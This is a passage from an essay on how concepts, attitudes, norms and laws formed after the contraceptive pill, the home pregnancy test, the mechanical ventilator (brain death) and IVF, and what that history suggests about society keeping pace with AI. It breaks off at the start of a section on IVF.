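# How social and moral norms caught up with past new technologies, and whether they could keep pace with AI

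## What has to catch up when a technology is new

New technologies sometimes put people in situations that nobody has had to judge before. From the early 1950s, mechanical ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains showed no activity, and doctors could not say whether these patients were alive. In vitro fertilisation moved conception from the body to the laboratory. The internet let strangers gather facts about a person that had once stayed within a shop, a clinic or a circle of friends. Each time, people had to work out a shared view of the new situation. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have tried to explain how this happens, how long it takes and why it sometimes fails.

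An AI system built to do what people want can only do so if they want something definite. When AI makes something possible that nobody has an opinion about yet, there may be no wish for the system to follow. Some people expect that we will keep forming wishes as fast as new possibilities appear, and earlier technologies offer evidence on whether that is likely.

### Five things that may have to form

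"Society's view" of a technology is made up of concepts, attitudes, preferences, norms and laws. A concept, such as "dead" or "parent", is a shared way of classifying things that rules and judgments depend on. An attitude is a person's approval or disapproval of a practice, which opinion polls measure. A preference is what a person would choose among options they understand. A norm is a rule of behaviour. People follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. They hold a moral norm to be right whether or not others follow it. A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces. A norm counts as settled when most people concerned know and accept it, so that they argue only about how to apply it.

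These five things can form years apart, as they did with the contraceptive pill in the United States. Official permission came early, when the Food and Drug Administration approved the first pill in 1960. Some women's preferences followed quickly. Survey figures cited in Chien-Tzu Cheng's *The Impact of Home Pregnancy Testing on Fertility and Women's Later-Life Outcomes* (2022) show that the share of women taking the pill when they first had sex rose from 5% to 11% in the early 1960s. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes how concepts, attitudes and norms took longer. The concept of medical treatment was in dispute, with some physicians arguing that the pill didn't qualify because women took it for social reasons. Many Catholics' attitudes softened during the 1960s, while those with more authority in the Church stayed opposed. Norms were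 still contested in 1969, when students and staff at a California public university debated whether the campus health service should supply contraception. In 1975 many country music stations refused to play Loretta Lynn's song "The Pill", although it became a top-five hit.

### Cultural lag

The best-known account of such delays is "cultural lag", a term the American sociologist William Ogburn coined in the 1922 book *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*. Ogburn argued that material culture (tools, machines, buildings) changes earlier and faster than non-material culture (rules, beliefs, ideals). Until non-material culture adjusts, people live in what Ogburn called maladjustment. The usual example is the car, which became common before towns had traffic rules or streets wide enough for it.

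The main weakness of the idea is that it assumes technology leads and culture follows, when culture often influences technology. *Thin Blue Line*, a history of the pregnancy test by the US National Institutes of Health, traces the demand for early testing in the 1970s to better prenatal care and legal abortion. Changes in law and medical custom had made an early result useful, and manufacturers then supplied the tests.

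John Mueller complained in 1938 that sociologists were applying "lag" to gaps that nobody could measure, and C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that the word presents a judgment about what ought to have changed as a statement about timing. Both complaints are fair, but they mostly don't apply if lag means only the time between when a technology raises a question that existing norms cannot resolve and when people settle on a norm that does. This definition leaves open what led to the technology and whether the eventual norm is good.

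### Policy vacuums

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor wrote that computers give people new capabilities and so new choices, and that often either no policy covers those choices or the existing policies seem inadequate. He called this lack of adequate norms a policy vacuum. Stealing an office computer doesn't create one, because everyone knows what theft is and what to do about it.

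Moor often found a conceptual vacuum behind the policy vacuum. Legislators who want to protect computer programs, for example, must first decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, a process, which patents cover, or an algorithm that nobody can own. Their choice also partly determines the facts, because it settles when two programs count as the same program. Moor also thought that people discover some of what they value by comparing policies, rather than starting with a complete list.

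Moor expected the deeper questions to arise late, once a technology had become part of an institution. Election officials had used computers to count votes for years, and the question was how well the machines counted. In 1984, American television networks used computer projections to announce the winner of the presidential election while people in over half the states were still voting, which raised the deeper question of what makes an election fair.

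### Technomoral change and moral uncertainty

Moor left much of the work of filling these vacuums to philosophical analysis. The theory of technomoral change (change in moral concepts, values or norms that technology partly brings about) focuses more on what people other than philosophers do. In the version that Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink set out in 2009, morality is mostly unconscious routine. People notice it when somebody breaks a rule, when two routines conflict, or when their routine can't handle a new problem. A new technology can create such a problem. "Cool" routine then turns into "hot" public argument, which may cool into a new routine.

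Nickel and colleagues accept much of this but think it doesn't explain why people get upset, for three reasons. First, routines can change without upsetting anyone. We can imagine people who preach chastity until the pill arrives and celebrate reproductive autonomy a year later, with no more trouble than someone has moving from the country to the city. Second, people can get upset before any routine changes, as when scientists show that parents could select a child's traits with a chip that nobody has used yet. Third, sometimes one old routine isn't replaced by one new one. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, led to several ideas of privacy that existed side by side.

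Nickel and colleagues amend this account by looking at what people do not know. They use "moral uncertainty" to mean being unsure which values apply to a situation, or how they apply. Philosophers usually use the term more narrowly, for a person's doubt about which moral theory is correct, but Nickel and colleagues found no reference to moral theories in the historical debates they examined, even the scholarly ones. People were asking what kind of situation they were in. Moral inquiry is the shared search for a concept or rule that would settle the matter, and it lasts only while agreement remains possible. A scandal can occur without uncertainty or inquiry. When carmakers used software to cheat emissions tests, the public was indignant but hardly uncertain.

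In practice, this means we can search the historical record for who was unsure, about what, and when their uncertainty began and ended. In the cases studied, signs of uncertainty first appear up to several years after a technology is introduced. They also stop while the public is still arguing, either because the people affected have found their own answer or because politics has displaced the inquiry. A lack of recorded uncertainty is therefore poor evidence that a norm has settled.

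In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Benedict Lane (2025) doubts that disruption starts inquiry. Refrigerators ended ice deliveries without making anyone unsure what keeping food fresh required, whereas ventilators left physicians unsure what their duty of care required. Nickel and colleagues would agree so far. But Lane argues that people can inquire together only if they already agree in many of their judgments, and that a truly disruptive technology breaks this agreement, so inquiry stalls. Nickel and colleagues suspect that social media does something like this by dividing people into groups that no longer share a discussion. The disagreement matters for measuring lag, because we can reasonably expect an inquiry started by disruption to end at some point, but a settled norm may never come if disruption destroys people's means of inquiring together.

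### Four dates

None of these theories includes a way to measure how long the process takes. Four dates give a rough measure, and the table lists them for the home pregnancy test, a small but well-documented case.

| Date | What it marks | Home pregnancy test, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technical possibility | Someone shows that the thing can be done | 1960 |
| First hard case | A situation arises that the old norms cannot handle | 1971 |
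| First authoritative rule | A court, legislature, regulator or leading professional body gives an answer | 1975 |
| Broad acceptance | Most people concerned know and accept the practice and its rules | Between 1988 and 2004 |

Lag is the time from the first hard case to broad acceptance. It excludes the years before the hard case because the old norms still worked then. All four dates vary from country to country, and the date of broad acceptance is always the least precise, because acceptance is gradual and the surveys needed to date it are often missing.

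### The home pregnancy test

The old norm was that a woman learned the result of a pregnancy test from her doctor. *The feminist appropriation of pregnancy testing in 1970s Britain*, by the historian Jesse Olszynko-Gryn (2017), describes how British laboratories from the late 1920s to the mid 1960s injected women's urine into mice, rabbits, frogs or toads and reported the results only to medical professionals. National Health Service doctors turned away "curiosity cases", healthy married women who merely wanted to know whether they were pregnant.

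In 1960 two researchers, L. Wide and C. A. Gemzell, replaced the animals used in pregnancy tests with a mixture of antibodies and red blood cells, which made the test much faster and cheaper. That year seems a better date for when a home test became technically possible than 1972, when NIH scientists published a far more precise method, because the kit that American women could buy in 1978 still contained sheep red blood cells. The idea of using the test outside a laboratory came later. MetaFilter's *Could women be trusted with their own pregnancy tests?* (2016), quoting the New York Times, dates it to 1967, when Margaret Crane, a 26-year-old product designer at the drug company Organon, noticed a rack of test tubes and wondered why a doctor had to be involved.

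In 1971, a mail-order firm in New York tried to sell Organon pregnancy test kits directly to consumers, and the US Public Health Service opposed it. Two years later, a New Jersey drugstore began offering private tests, and the state medical examiner questioned whether that was legal, according to an article by Pagan Kennedy excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Could Women Be Trusted With Their Own Pregnancy Tests?* (2016). The chemistry was much the same as in a clinic, but no rule covered a woman learning the result without a clinician.

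A federal court gave the first authoritative answer by deciding whether a home pregnancy test was a "drug". The FDA had seized several thousand kits called OVA II, with which a woman added acid and alkali to her urine and compared the colours. If the kit was a drug, the maker needed the FDA's approval before selling it, and the statute's definition of a drug included articles for diagnosing disease. In 1969 the Supreme Court had applied that definition to a paper disc for testing antibiotics. Judge Biunno (1975), in *United States v. Article of Drug-Ova II*, declined to extend it further. The disc was for patients already known to be ill, whereas both sides agreed that pregnancy is a normal function of the body. The kit was therefore only "a test for news, which may be either good news or bad news". The judge refused to rule on the separate question of whether OVA II worked, and said it might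 be the best test ever devised or useless.

The medical devices law of 1976 soon gave regulators another route. It sorted devices into three classes by their potential for harm and misuse, and under it the FDA approved e.p.t., the first home kit on the general American market, which was ready for sale by the end of 1977. (Cheng dates the approval itself to the end of 1977, while NIH separates approval from sale, which probably explains the discrepancy.) California had meanwhile passed its own legislation. Cunningham (1976), in *California's position on pregnancy testing*, defended it, arguing that women might do the test badly, that the chemicals were hazardous, that a professional would have to confirm the result anyway, and that a woman testing alone might not reach proper care.

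Many doctors shared these fears. The Texas Medical Association warned that home testers might neglect prenatal care, and in 1978 a doctor told the New York Times that customers struggled with "even relatively simple instructions". Nickel and colleagues also cite a letter by Entwistle (1976), in *Do-it-yourself pregnancy tests*, as a sign of medical resistance, though Entwistle objects to untrained people using clinical kits of all sorts and worries openly about the reputation of laboratory technology as a profession. But *McCall's* magazine reported in 1978 that the physicians it had interviewed endorsed the idea.

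Users were largely pleased with the kit. "I always thought it was nice that we knew before my doctor did," one recalled. But advice books and magazines linked it with promiscuity, so many women travelled to another town to buy it without being recognised. The kit raised different questions for different people, which Nickel and colleagues call differential disruption. Doctors asked who had the authority to pronounce a woman pregnant, while women asked whom to tell and what to do next.

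Women's organisations took different approaches to pregnancy testing, so the dispute was not simply between doctors and women. In Britain, where the Predictor home test went on sale in 1971, the Women's National Commission, an umbrella body for women's organisations, urged a ban on "unreliable" self-testing kits in 1972. In the same years, feminist groups were setting up their own testing services. Olszynko-Gryn found that by 1976 the Bristol service was doing about 500 tests a year, compared with the 800 that the local hospital did for family planning clinics.

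The worry about the accuracy of home pregnancy tests was partly justified. In the late 1970s, about 97% of positive results were right, but only about 80% of first negative ones. Regulators who expected "frightened 13-year-olds" to be the main customers were wrong, since the kits appealed to college-age and married women, many of them hoping for a child. Doctors who feared that women would neglect prenatal care and advertisers who promised that they would start it earlier both seem to have been mistaken. Cheng compared American counties with more and fewer drugstores before and after the kits arrived, and found no change in when women began care. Fertility rates among women aged 15 to 29, which had been rising, leveled off from 1978, but only where both drugstores and abortion providers were easier to reach.

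Broad acceptance is harder to date, because the available figures measure use, not approval. In a 1988 national survey, about a quarter of pregnant women had used a home kit for that pregnancy, or a third after adjustment. By then the FDA had authorised 20 brands (Los Angeles Times, 1987). *Accuracy of Early Results with Home Pregnancy Test Kits* (Miller, 2004), a note in a journal for family doctors, whose profession had once objected to the kits, described them as the most commonly used disposable health tests sold over the counter. By 2016, eight in ten women were learning of a pregnancy from a test bought at a pharmacy (WBUR, 2016). Counting from 1971, broad acceptance took about 17 years if the use reported in the 1988 survey is enough to show it, or 33 if it is dated to the 2004 note, compared with four years for the court.

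## Brain death: forming a new concept after the mechanical ventilator

The mechanical ventilator led to a harder dispute than the home pregnancy test did, because people could no longer agree on what death was. With the test, they agreed on what pregnancy was and argued over who should be able to detect it.

For centuries doctors had relied mainly on breathing and heartbeat to tell whether someone was dead. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, a medical review, traces the special importance of the heartbeat to William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood in 1628. In the nineteenth century doctors began to listen for the heartbeat with a stethoscope, which helped when the pulse was slow and weak. Lawyers used the same signs. The 1891 edition of Black's Law Dictionary, cited in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous*, counted a person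 as dead once breathing and heartbeat had stopped.

Before ventilators, nobody had to choose whether death meant the loss of the heart, the lungs or the brain, because they failed together. If the brain stops working, it no longer drives breathing, the blood runs out of oxygen and the heart stops. If the heart stops first, the brain gets no blood and soon dies too. A ventilator can keep the heart beating after the brain stops working, because it pumps air into the lungs to supply the blood with oxygen, and the heart can beat without signals from the brain. Doctors now had patients who were warm and had a pulse, but whose brains had permanently stopped working. The old signs conflicted in these patients, since their inability to breathe unaided indicated death while their heartbeat indicated life.

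*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025), a history of the American debate, separates two things that the word "death" had covered. Biological death is a process that ends when the body no longer functions as a unit. "Social-practical" death is a status that turns a patient into a corpse and changes what doctors, relatives and the law owe to that person. While the process was short, people could treat it as a single moment and attach the status to it. Once doctors could interrupt or prolong the process, somebody had to decide when the status changed.

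### Patients nobody could describe

The uncertainty began with the doctors who ran the ventilators. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, whom Nickel and colleagues quote, said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them or rate them or anything", and examining them was chaotic.

Some doctors looked to the Church for help. Bruno Haid, the head of anaesthesia at the university surgical clinic in Innsbruck, put three moral questions about resuscitation to Pope Pius XII. The pope answered on 24 November 1957 in an address to doctors, *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica* (1957). He held that nobody is obliged to use "extraordinary means" to prolong life, and he left it to doctors, especially anaesthetists, to give "a clear and precise definition" of death. One American newspaper then reported that doctors had the right to do everything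 possible to keep patients alive, but another reported that they could withdraw artificial support.

Two years later, the French physicians Mollaret and Goulon described patients in what they called *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. According to *Brain death*, a clinical overview, these patients did not breathe, had no brainstem reflexes, and showed no electrical activity in the brain. Doctors used the term as a diagnosis for some years, but the diagnosis did not establish whether a patient was dead.

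Transplant surgeons had their own reasons to ask whether death should be redefined. The first successful kidney transplant took place in 1954, but most organs can't come from a living donor, and organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing. At a Ciba Foundation symposium in 1966, doctors and scholars from several fields discussed the question. They did not agree on whether to change the definition or on what the new signs of death should be, and some warned against changing it only to make transplants easier.

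The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, therefore followed the old definition of death. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, a 2026 review, describes how Christiaan Barnard's team in South Africa prepared a young woman with a fatal head injury for surgery and then switched off her ventilator. Her heart stopped. The team waited until it had shown no electrical activity for five minutes, and a medical examiner pronounced her dead before the surgeons opened her chest. No country had a law on brain death at the time.

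### Gap, overlap or misalignment

Philosophers of technology have tried to say what kind of trouble the ventilator caused. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, distinguish three ways in which a technology can disrupt concepts:

- In a **conceptual gap**, people have no concept that describes the new situation well enough to guide what they do.
- In a **conceptual overlap**, two or more existing concepts seem to fit, and people are unsure which to use.
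- In a **conceptual misalignment**, an existing concept seems to fit, but applying it works against what people value.

Misalignment is the least obvious of the three. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, gives the example of the "public sphere" in which a democracy's citizens debate. Social media gives non-citizens the same access to the debate, so people can keep using the old concept without noticing that it no longer fits the idea of citizens governing themselves.

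Hopster and Löhr classify brain death as a gap, which doctors closed by introducing a new concept. Hopster had earlier called it an overlap. Marchiori and Scharp think, in *What is conceptual disruption?* (2024), that each label is right for a different moment. They prefer "conflict" to "overlap", since two concepts can overlap harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do. In their account, a conflict came first, because the old signs of death no longer occurred together. Experts resolved it by redefining death in terms of brain activity, which left a gap, because there was no word for a dead patient with a beating heart.

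| Stage | On a ventilator, brain active | On a ventilator, brain inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Old concept of death | Unclear: heart beating, but no unaided breathing | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Death redefined by brain activity | Alive | Dead, but with no name for the condition |
| New concept added | Alive | Brain dead, and therefore dead |

Marchiori and Scharp say their account is simplified, and the dates suggest a different order of events. Fisher had no words for these patients in 1955, and Mollaret and Goulon supplied some in 1959, nine years before the best-known proposal to redefine death. The gap appeared first, as doctors treated patients, and they had partly filled it before anyone settled the conflict over the word "dead".

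The order matters because people only have to accept a new word to fill a gap, but they have to give up an existing belief to resolve a conflict. Here that belief is that a person with a beating heart is alive, and many people still hold it.

### The Harvard committee

Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, persuaded its dean to set up a committee on the question. Its members included a theologian and a historian of science. Beecher was what political scientists call a norm entrepreneur, someone who works to establish a new norm. He was interested in what to do at the bedside. (Clinton calls him a neurologist, but The Harvard Crimson lists him as a professor of anaesthesiology.)

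The committee published its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), on 5 August. Its stated purpose was to make irreversible coma "a new criterion for death", for two reasons. First, patients who would never recover were a heavy burden on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds. Second, obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. According to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* (Verheijde, Rady and Potts, 2018), the patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, breathing or reflexes. Where a machine was available, a flat electroencephalogram, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, served as confirmation.

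The committee's members were confident that they could tell which patients would never wake up. Calling those patients dead was a further step, which the ethicist Robert Truog called "not entirely intuitive" in Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). The members debated whether to offer criteria for irreversible coma, criteria for brain death or a new definition of death.

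Clinton attributes the further step to doctors having no accepted way to switch off a living patient's ventilator. American courts did not establish that a patient's representative could refuse life-sustaining treatment until the Quinlan case of 1976. But if the patient was already dead, nobody had a duty to continue treatment, and neither turning off the ventilator nor removing the heart would kill anyone.

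Scholars still disagree about how much transplantation influenced the new definition. Nickel and colleagues report that some committee members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation, while Beecher was mainly concerned with hopeless coma. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, a paper critical of the new definition, treats brain death as a means of increasing the supply of organs, but also cites Wijdicks, who concluded that transplantation was not the main reason for the definition. Since the committee named both problems in its opening lines, it seems safest to say that both mattered and that the redefinition happened to solve both.

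Doctors adopted the criteria quickly. In the late 1960s, the World Medical Association and medical bodies in France were moving toward a similar position. People outside medicine were less receptive, and by January 1971 philosophers and theologians were attacking the committee's work.

### A new concept under an old rule

Surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead. This is now called the dead donor rule. Keulartz and others, quoted by Nickel and colleagues, argue that the rule stayed the same while the definition of death changed, so that surgeons could do something new without breaking it. But Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, describe the rule as one of the new norms that came with brain death. Barnard's operation supports Keulartz's view, because the team waited for the donor's heart to stop, at some risk to the organ. Waiting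 would make little sense unless they already thought that a donor had to be dead.

Hopster and colleagues are more convincing on how the concept shaped moral judgments. They build on the work of the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Sætra, who say that technology changes morality by altering people's decisions, relationships and perceptions. The ventilator altered decisions by giving doctors the option of keeping a body going after the brain had failed, but they still had to judge whether doing so was right. According to Hopster and colleagues, people use concepts to arrive at a moral rule for a new option, a process they call conceptual mediation. Once doctors described a patient as "brain dead", they could apply everything they already believed about the dead. Had they described the same patient as "hopelessly ill", they would have had to apply the rules for the living, which in 1968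 gave no clear answer.

In the same paper, Hopster and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weak claim is that concepts often play this part in moral change. The moderate claim is that they always do, because a change counts as moral only if people start applying words such as "duty" or "permissible" differently. The strong claim is that moral change always requires a new or altered concept. Hopster and colleagues find the moderate claim plausible but do not try to prove it. Brain death can't prove it either, because a single case supports only the weak claim. They add that concepts can also hold back moral change, when people fit a new situation into a familiar category and keep their existing rules.

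A concept can pass on moral guidance in this way only if people accept that it applies. A relative who doubts that the patient is dead is not helped by hearing that the patient is "brain dead". Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that philosophers overstate what a new concept can achieve alone, and that brain death could restore guidance only by addressing the underlying moral considerations.

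### From Bruce Tucker to a uniform law

The first serious legal test arose before the Harvard committee had reported. In May 1968 Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall, arrived at the Medical College of Virginia. The doctor treating him saw no prospect of recovery. About twenty hours later a transplant team led by Richard Lower removed his heart and kidneys. Tucker's family had not consented and sued for wrongful death.

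The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated because his brain had stopped functioning. This was the first time an American court had accepted loss of brain function as legal death. The outcome depended on when Tucker died rather than on the missing consent. For his family, the new concept came after the operation and was used to justify what doctors had already done.

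Surgeons in Kansas did not want to wait for the courts. A Kansas court had upheld the circulatory definition of death in 1967, and the transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center asked for a statute to protect its doctors. Kansas passed the first such law in 1970. It gave two definitions of death, the absence of circulation and the "absence of spontaneous brain function", and referred explicitly to transplantation.

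Beecher opposed such laws, arguing that the field was changing too fast and that the "crippling power of the courts" had held medicine back before. The lawyer Ian Kennedy also wanted to keep the law flexible. Don Harper Mills, a scholar of law and medicine, replied in effect that doctors could not count on judges to accept a medical consensus, and he praised Kansas for acting.

Even supporters of legislation disliked the wording. Two definitions suggested two kinds of death, and the reference to transplants suggested that a patient might count as dead sooner if somebody wanted the organs. In 1972 the legal scholar Alexander Capron and the physician and ethicist Leon Kass proposed a way out. They divided the problem into four levels:

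1. the basic concept of death
2. general physiological standards, such as loss of brain function
3. operational criteria for telling when a standard is met
4. specific tests

They argued that legislators should act only at the second level, leaving the first to philosophers and the third and fourth to doctors, who could improve their tests without a new law. Their model statute did not mention transplantation. It allowed doctors to use the brain standard only when a machine made heartbeat and breathing unreliable as signs of life.

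Several states adopted this model, but others followed Kansas or wrote their own. In 1975 the American Bar Association added a version that recognised only brain death. Doctors still pronounced most people dead when their heart and lungs stopped, so some states had to amend it to include both definitions again. By 1980, whether a patient was legally dead could depend on the state.

In August 1980, the commissioners who draft model laws for the American states published the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the Act, a person is dead after either the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or the irreversible cessation of "all functions of the entire brain", including the brain stem. Doctors must determine death by accepted medical standards, which the Act does not list. The American Medical Association and the American Bar Association dropped their own proposals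 to support it. The federal President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, whose executive director was Capron, explained the reasoning in its July 1981 report, *Defining Death*.

### Three places to draw the line

During the 1970s, people held three positions on how much of the brain has to fail for a person to count as dead. The phrase "all functions of the entire brain" settled the dispute.

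The most restrictive view required the physical destruction of the whole brain. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and two co-authors argued in 1979 that loss of function is not the same as destruction. In their view, doctors can't prove that a brain that has stopped working will never start again, so they should regard every comatose patient as alive. The President's Commission replied that the old criteria had never required proof of destruction, since doctors pronounced people dead when the heart stopped without first checking that it had been destroyed.

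The most permissive position, the "higher brain" view, required only the permanent loss of consciousness. The philosopher Robert Veatch held that consciousness is the essential feature of being human, so that someone who has lost it for good is dead, even if the brain stem still works and the body breathes unaided.

Three philosophers objected to Veatch's view. Richard Roelofs pointed out that nobody doubts a frog survives the removal of its brain tissue, and saw no reason to treat humans differently. Elizabeth Linehan accepted Veatch's premise that it is wrong to treat a corpse as a living person, but thought it worse to treat a living person as a corpse. Doctors might make that mistake, since a patient who can't interact with others may still be conscious. Douglas Walton found Veatch's view coherent, but noted that doctors could establish the irreversible loss of the whole brain with far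 more certainty than the loss of consciousness alone.

Later research has strengthened Linehan's point. Verheijde and colleagues cite studies that detected awareness in some severely brain-injured patients whom doctors had examined and judged unconscious. They also use these studies to argue against brain death. The argument seems weaker there, because those patients had injured brains, whereas brain death requires the whole brain to have stopped.

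The whole-brain position, in the middle, required every part of the brain to stop functioning but not to be destroyed. It won mostly for practical reasons. If legislators had required destruction, doctors could almost never have declared a ventilated patient dead, and the shortages of beds and organs would have continued. If they had adopted the higher-brain view, families would have had to accept that a relative who was breathing without a machine was dead. The Commission thought that this view departed too far from tradition to win support, and that doctors could not yet test reliably for the loss of higher-brain function. The whole-brain standard solved both of the Harvard committee's problems with the least change to who was already regarded as dead.

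### Agreement on criteria without agreement on the concept

None of this explained why a person without a working brain is dead. Clinton shows that those who designed the Act left that question unanswered on purpose. Beecher had written in 1970 that "only a very bold man" would try to define death, and had offered criteria instead. In 1978, Roelofs similarly distinguished whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle, from whether we should treat it as death. Doctors could answer the second question without answering the first.

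The Commission agreed, writing that "philosophical refinement beyond a certain point may not be necessary", and feared that too much of it would reduce support for the Act. People who disagreed about what death is could still vote for the same two criteria.

The Act contains no rationale, but the Commission's report does. According to Verheijde and colleagues, the report described death as the moment when the body's systems stop forming "an integrated whole", and took the brain to be the main organ that integrates them. But researchers found that the bodies of some brain-dead patients go on fighting infection, healing wounds and maintaining their temperature, and in 2008 another federal body, the President's Council on Bioethics, abandoned this rationale. The Council argued instead that a living organism has to engage with its surroundings, and that an unconscious patient with no drive to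 breathe no longer does. The neurologist Alan Shewmon objected that some conscious patients with damage to the lower brain stem have no drive to breathe either.

The justification for the legal rule changed, but the rule did not. Supporters can take this as a sign that the rule never depended on the theory, and critics can take it as a sign that the rule's defenders were looking for reasons to keep a conclusion they already had.

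Some people in 1980 thought the question could not wait. The neurologist James Bernat, with Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, proposed a statute that defined all death as the loss of brain function and treated a stopped heart only as evidence of it. They conceded that the Uniform Act would work for most patients, but insisted that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases". The Commission thought their version broke with tradition unnecessarily.

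### A working norm or a postponed dispute

There are two ways to read this history. In the first, Americans faced a situation for which they had no concept, and the Act gave them a working norm twelve years after the Harvard report and about 25 years after the first hard case, Fisher's patients in 1955. In the second, they agreed on the wording and put off the dispute.

The first reading has considerable support, because doctors in many countries apply the norm every day. Clinton counts 37 states where the Act is law. *Death pluralism* (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023) reports that at least 83 countries have protocols for determining brain death. In Spain, more than 65% of transplants use organs from brain-dead donors.

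What happened when lawyers tried to update the Act supports the second reading. The Uniform Law Commission, which had drafted the Act, began a revision in 2020. One difficulty was the phrase "all functions". In some patients who meet the medical tests for brain death, the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hormones, keeps working. No one disputes this, but people disagree about whether it counts as a function of the brain. If it does, doctors are declaring some patients dead who are alive under the Act's wording. The word "irreversible" had also become harder to apply as resuscitation improved. The drafters could not agree, and in 2023 they paused the revision indefinitely, saying they still hoped "mid-level principles will become apparent".

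In December 2025 Clinton still described the revision as paused and argued that Bernat's warning had come true. That seems right about the wording, but the failure to revise the Act also shows how firmly the old rule is in place. Doctors went on using the Act while those who wanted to change it could not agree on a replacement.

Families have challenged the rule more directly, and Clinton describes a growing number of lawsuits that contest the concept of brain death itself. In the best-known case, the parents of Jahi McMath went to court to stop a hospital from withdrawing treatment after doctors had declared her brain dead, and machines sustained her body for years. Some experts argued that the doctors had misdiagnosed her. A dispute over a diagnosis is about how to apply the norm, and can arise with any settled norm, but parents who say that brain death isn't death are rejecting the norm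 itself.

Some legislators have made exceptions for people who reject brain death. New Jersey lets a family refuse a declaration of brain death on religious grounds, so that a patient who meets the medical standard stays legally alive. Israel has a similar exception. New York, California and Illinois require some accommodation and mostly leave the details to hospitals. The chair of the President's Commission had wanted the whole country to use the same rule about who is dead, but New Jersey's exception means it does not.

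Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies, with 18,603 participants, which found that people generally do not understand the basic biology of brain death or its legal status, or know that surgeons take organs while the donor's heart is still beating. In an Australian study, 29.8% of the public either thought that a brain-dead patient was not dead or were unsure.

Professionals also have doubts, although most of those who care for brain-dead patients consider the standard reliable. In a survey in France, Spain and the United States, 49% thought doctors should not stop ventilation against the wishes of the family or the patient, and 41% would agree that doctors shouldn't declare death against those wishes. Presumably few of them would say the same about a patient whose heart had stopped.

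One opinion article, *Death in the Eyes of the Beholder* (Fry-Revere and Bastani, 2010), says that Americans accept the brain criteria "almost unanimously" and have come to distrust the older circulatory ones. It gives no figures for this, so the review of surveys deserves more weight. The two may still be partly compatible, because someone can believe that death means the death of the brain without knowing that a brain-dead patient has a pulse, and may then resist the diagnosis at the bedside.

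Each reading fits only some people. If a norm is settled when most people concerned know and accept it, this one is largely settled among legislators and the doctors who apply it, but less so among patients and families. Many of them go along with the rule without understanding it, and some object once they understand it. The compromise of 1980 worked because few people have to ask what death is, but families in intensive care do, and the Act contains no reason for them to accept the doctors' answer.

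### The same machine in Japan

Other countries addressed the same question at different speeds. *Milestones in the history of neurocritical care* reports that doctors in Germany began to discuss brain death in 1968 and that the German Medical Association has regularly updated its diagnostic rules since 1982, a timetable close to the American one. Japan's parliament did not pass a law allowing surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, 27 years after the Kansas law.

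Scholars often attribute the delay to Japanese religious and cultural traditions, which may be part of the explanation. But Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on how many people reject brain death for other reasons, such as common sense. Religious objections also exist outside Asia. In a survey of rabbis, 97% knew that brain death is legally equivalent to death, but one in four did not believe that it is death.

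Japan also reached a different kind of answer, a law that lets people choose, in agreement with their family, whether doctors should declare them dead based on the brain or on the heart and lungs. While Americans had avoided the philosophical question by keeping it out of the statute, the Japanese let each person decide it, so two patients in the same condition can differ in whether they are legally dead.

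## In vitro fertilisation: how approval formed and where it stopped

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) met less resistance than brain death did, at least at first. Within two weeks of the first IVF birth, most Americans told pollsters they favoured its use by married couples. Americans disagreed about what could be done with embryos left over from treatment, and they still do.

### What the procedure made possible

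In IVF, a doctor removes eggs from a woman's ovaries and an embryologist mixes them with sperm in a dish. An embryo that forms grows for a few days before the doctor places it in the womb. In 1969, the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in a laboratory. Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe needed nine more years to achieve a birth. Louise Brown was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978.

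While an embryo is outside the body, people can examine, freeze, donate or discard it. Louise Brown's parents had no spare embryos to decide about because doctors had collected only one egg. Clinics soon began giving women hormones so that several eggs ripened at once. This improved the chance of pregnancy but often left spare embryos, which clinics could freeze from the early 1980s.

IVF also allowed motherhood to be divided among three women, with one supplying the egg, another carrying the pregnancy and a third raising the child. Artificial insemination with donor sperm had already separated a child's genetic father from the man who raised it. Time's *The New Origins of Life* explained that a surrogate mother had usually been inseminated with the husband's sperm, which made her the genetic mother too, but that she could now carry an embryo made from the couple's own egg and sperm.

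### Did revulsion turn into approval?

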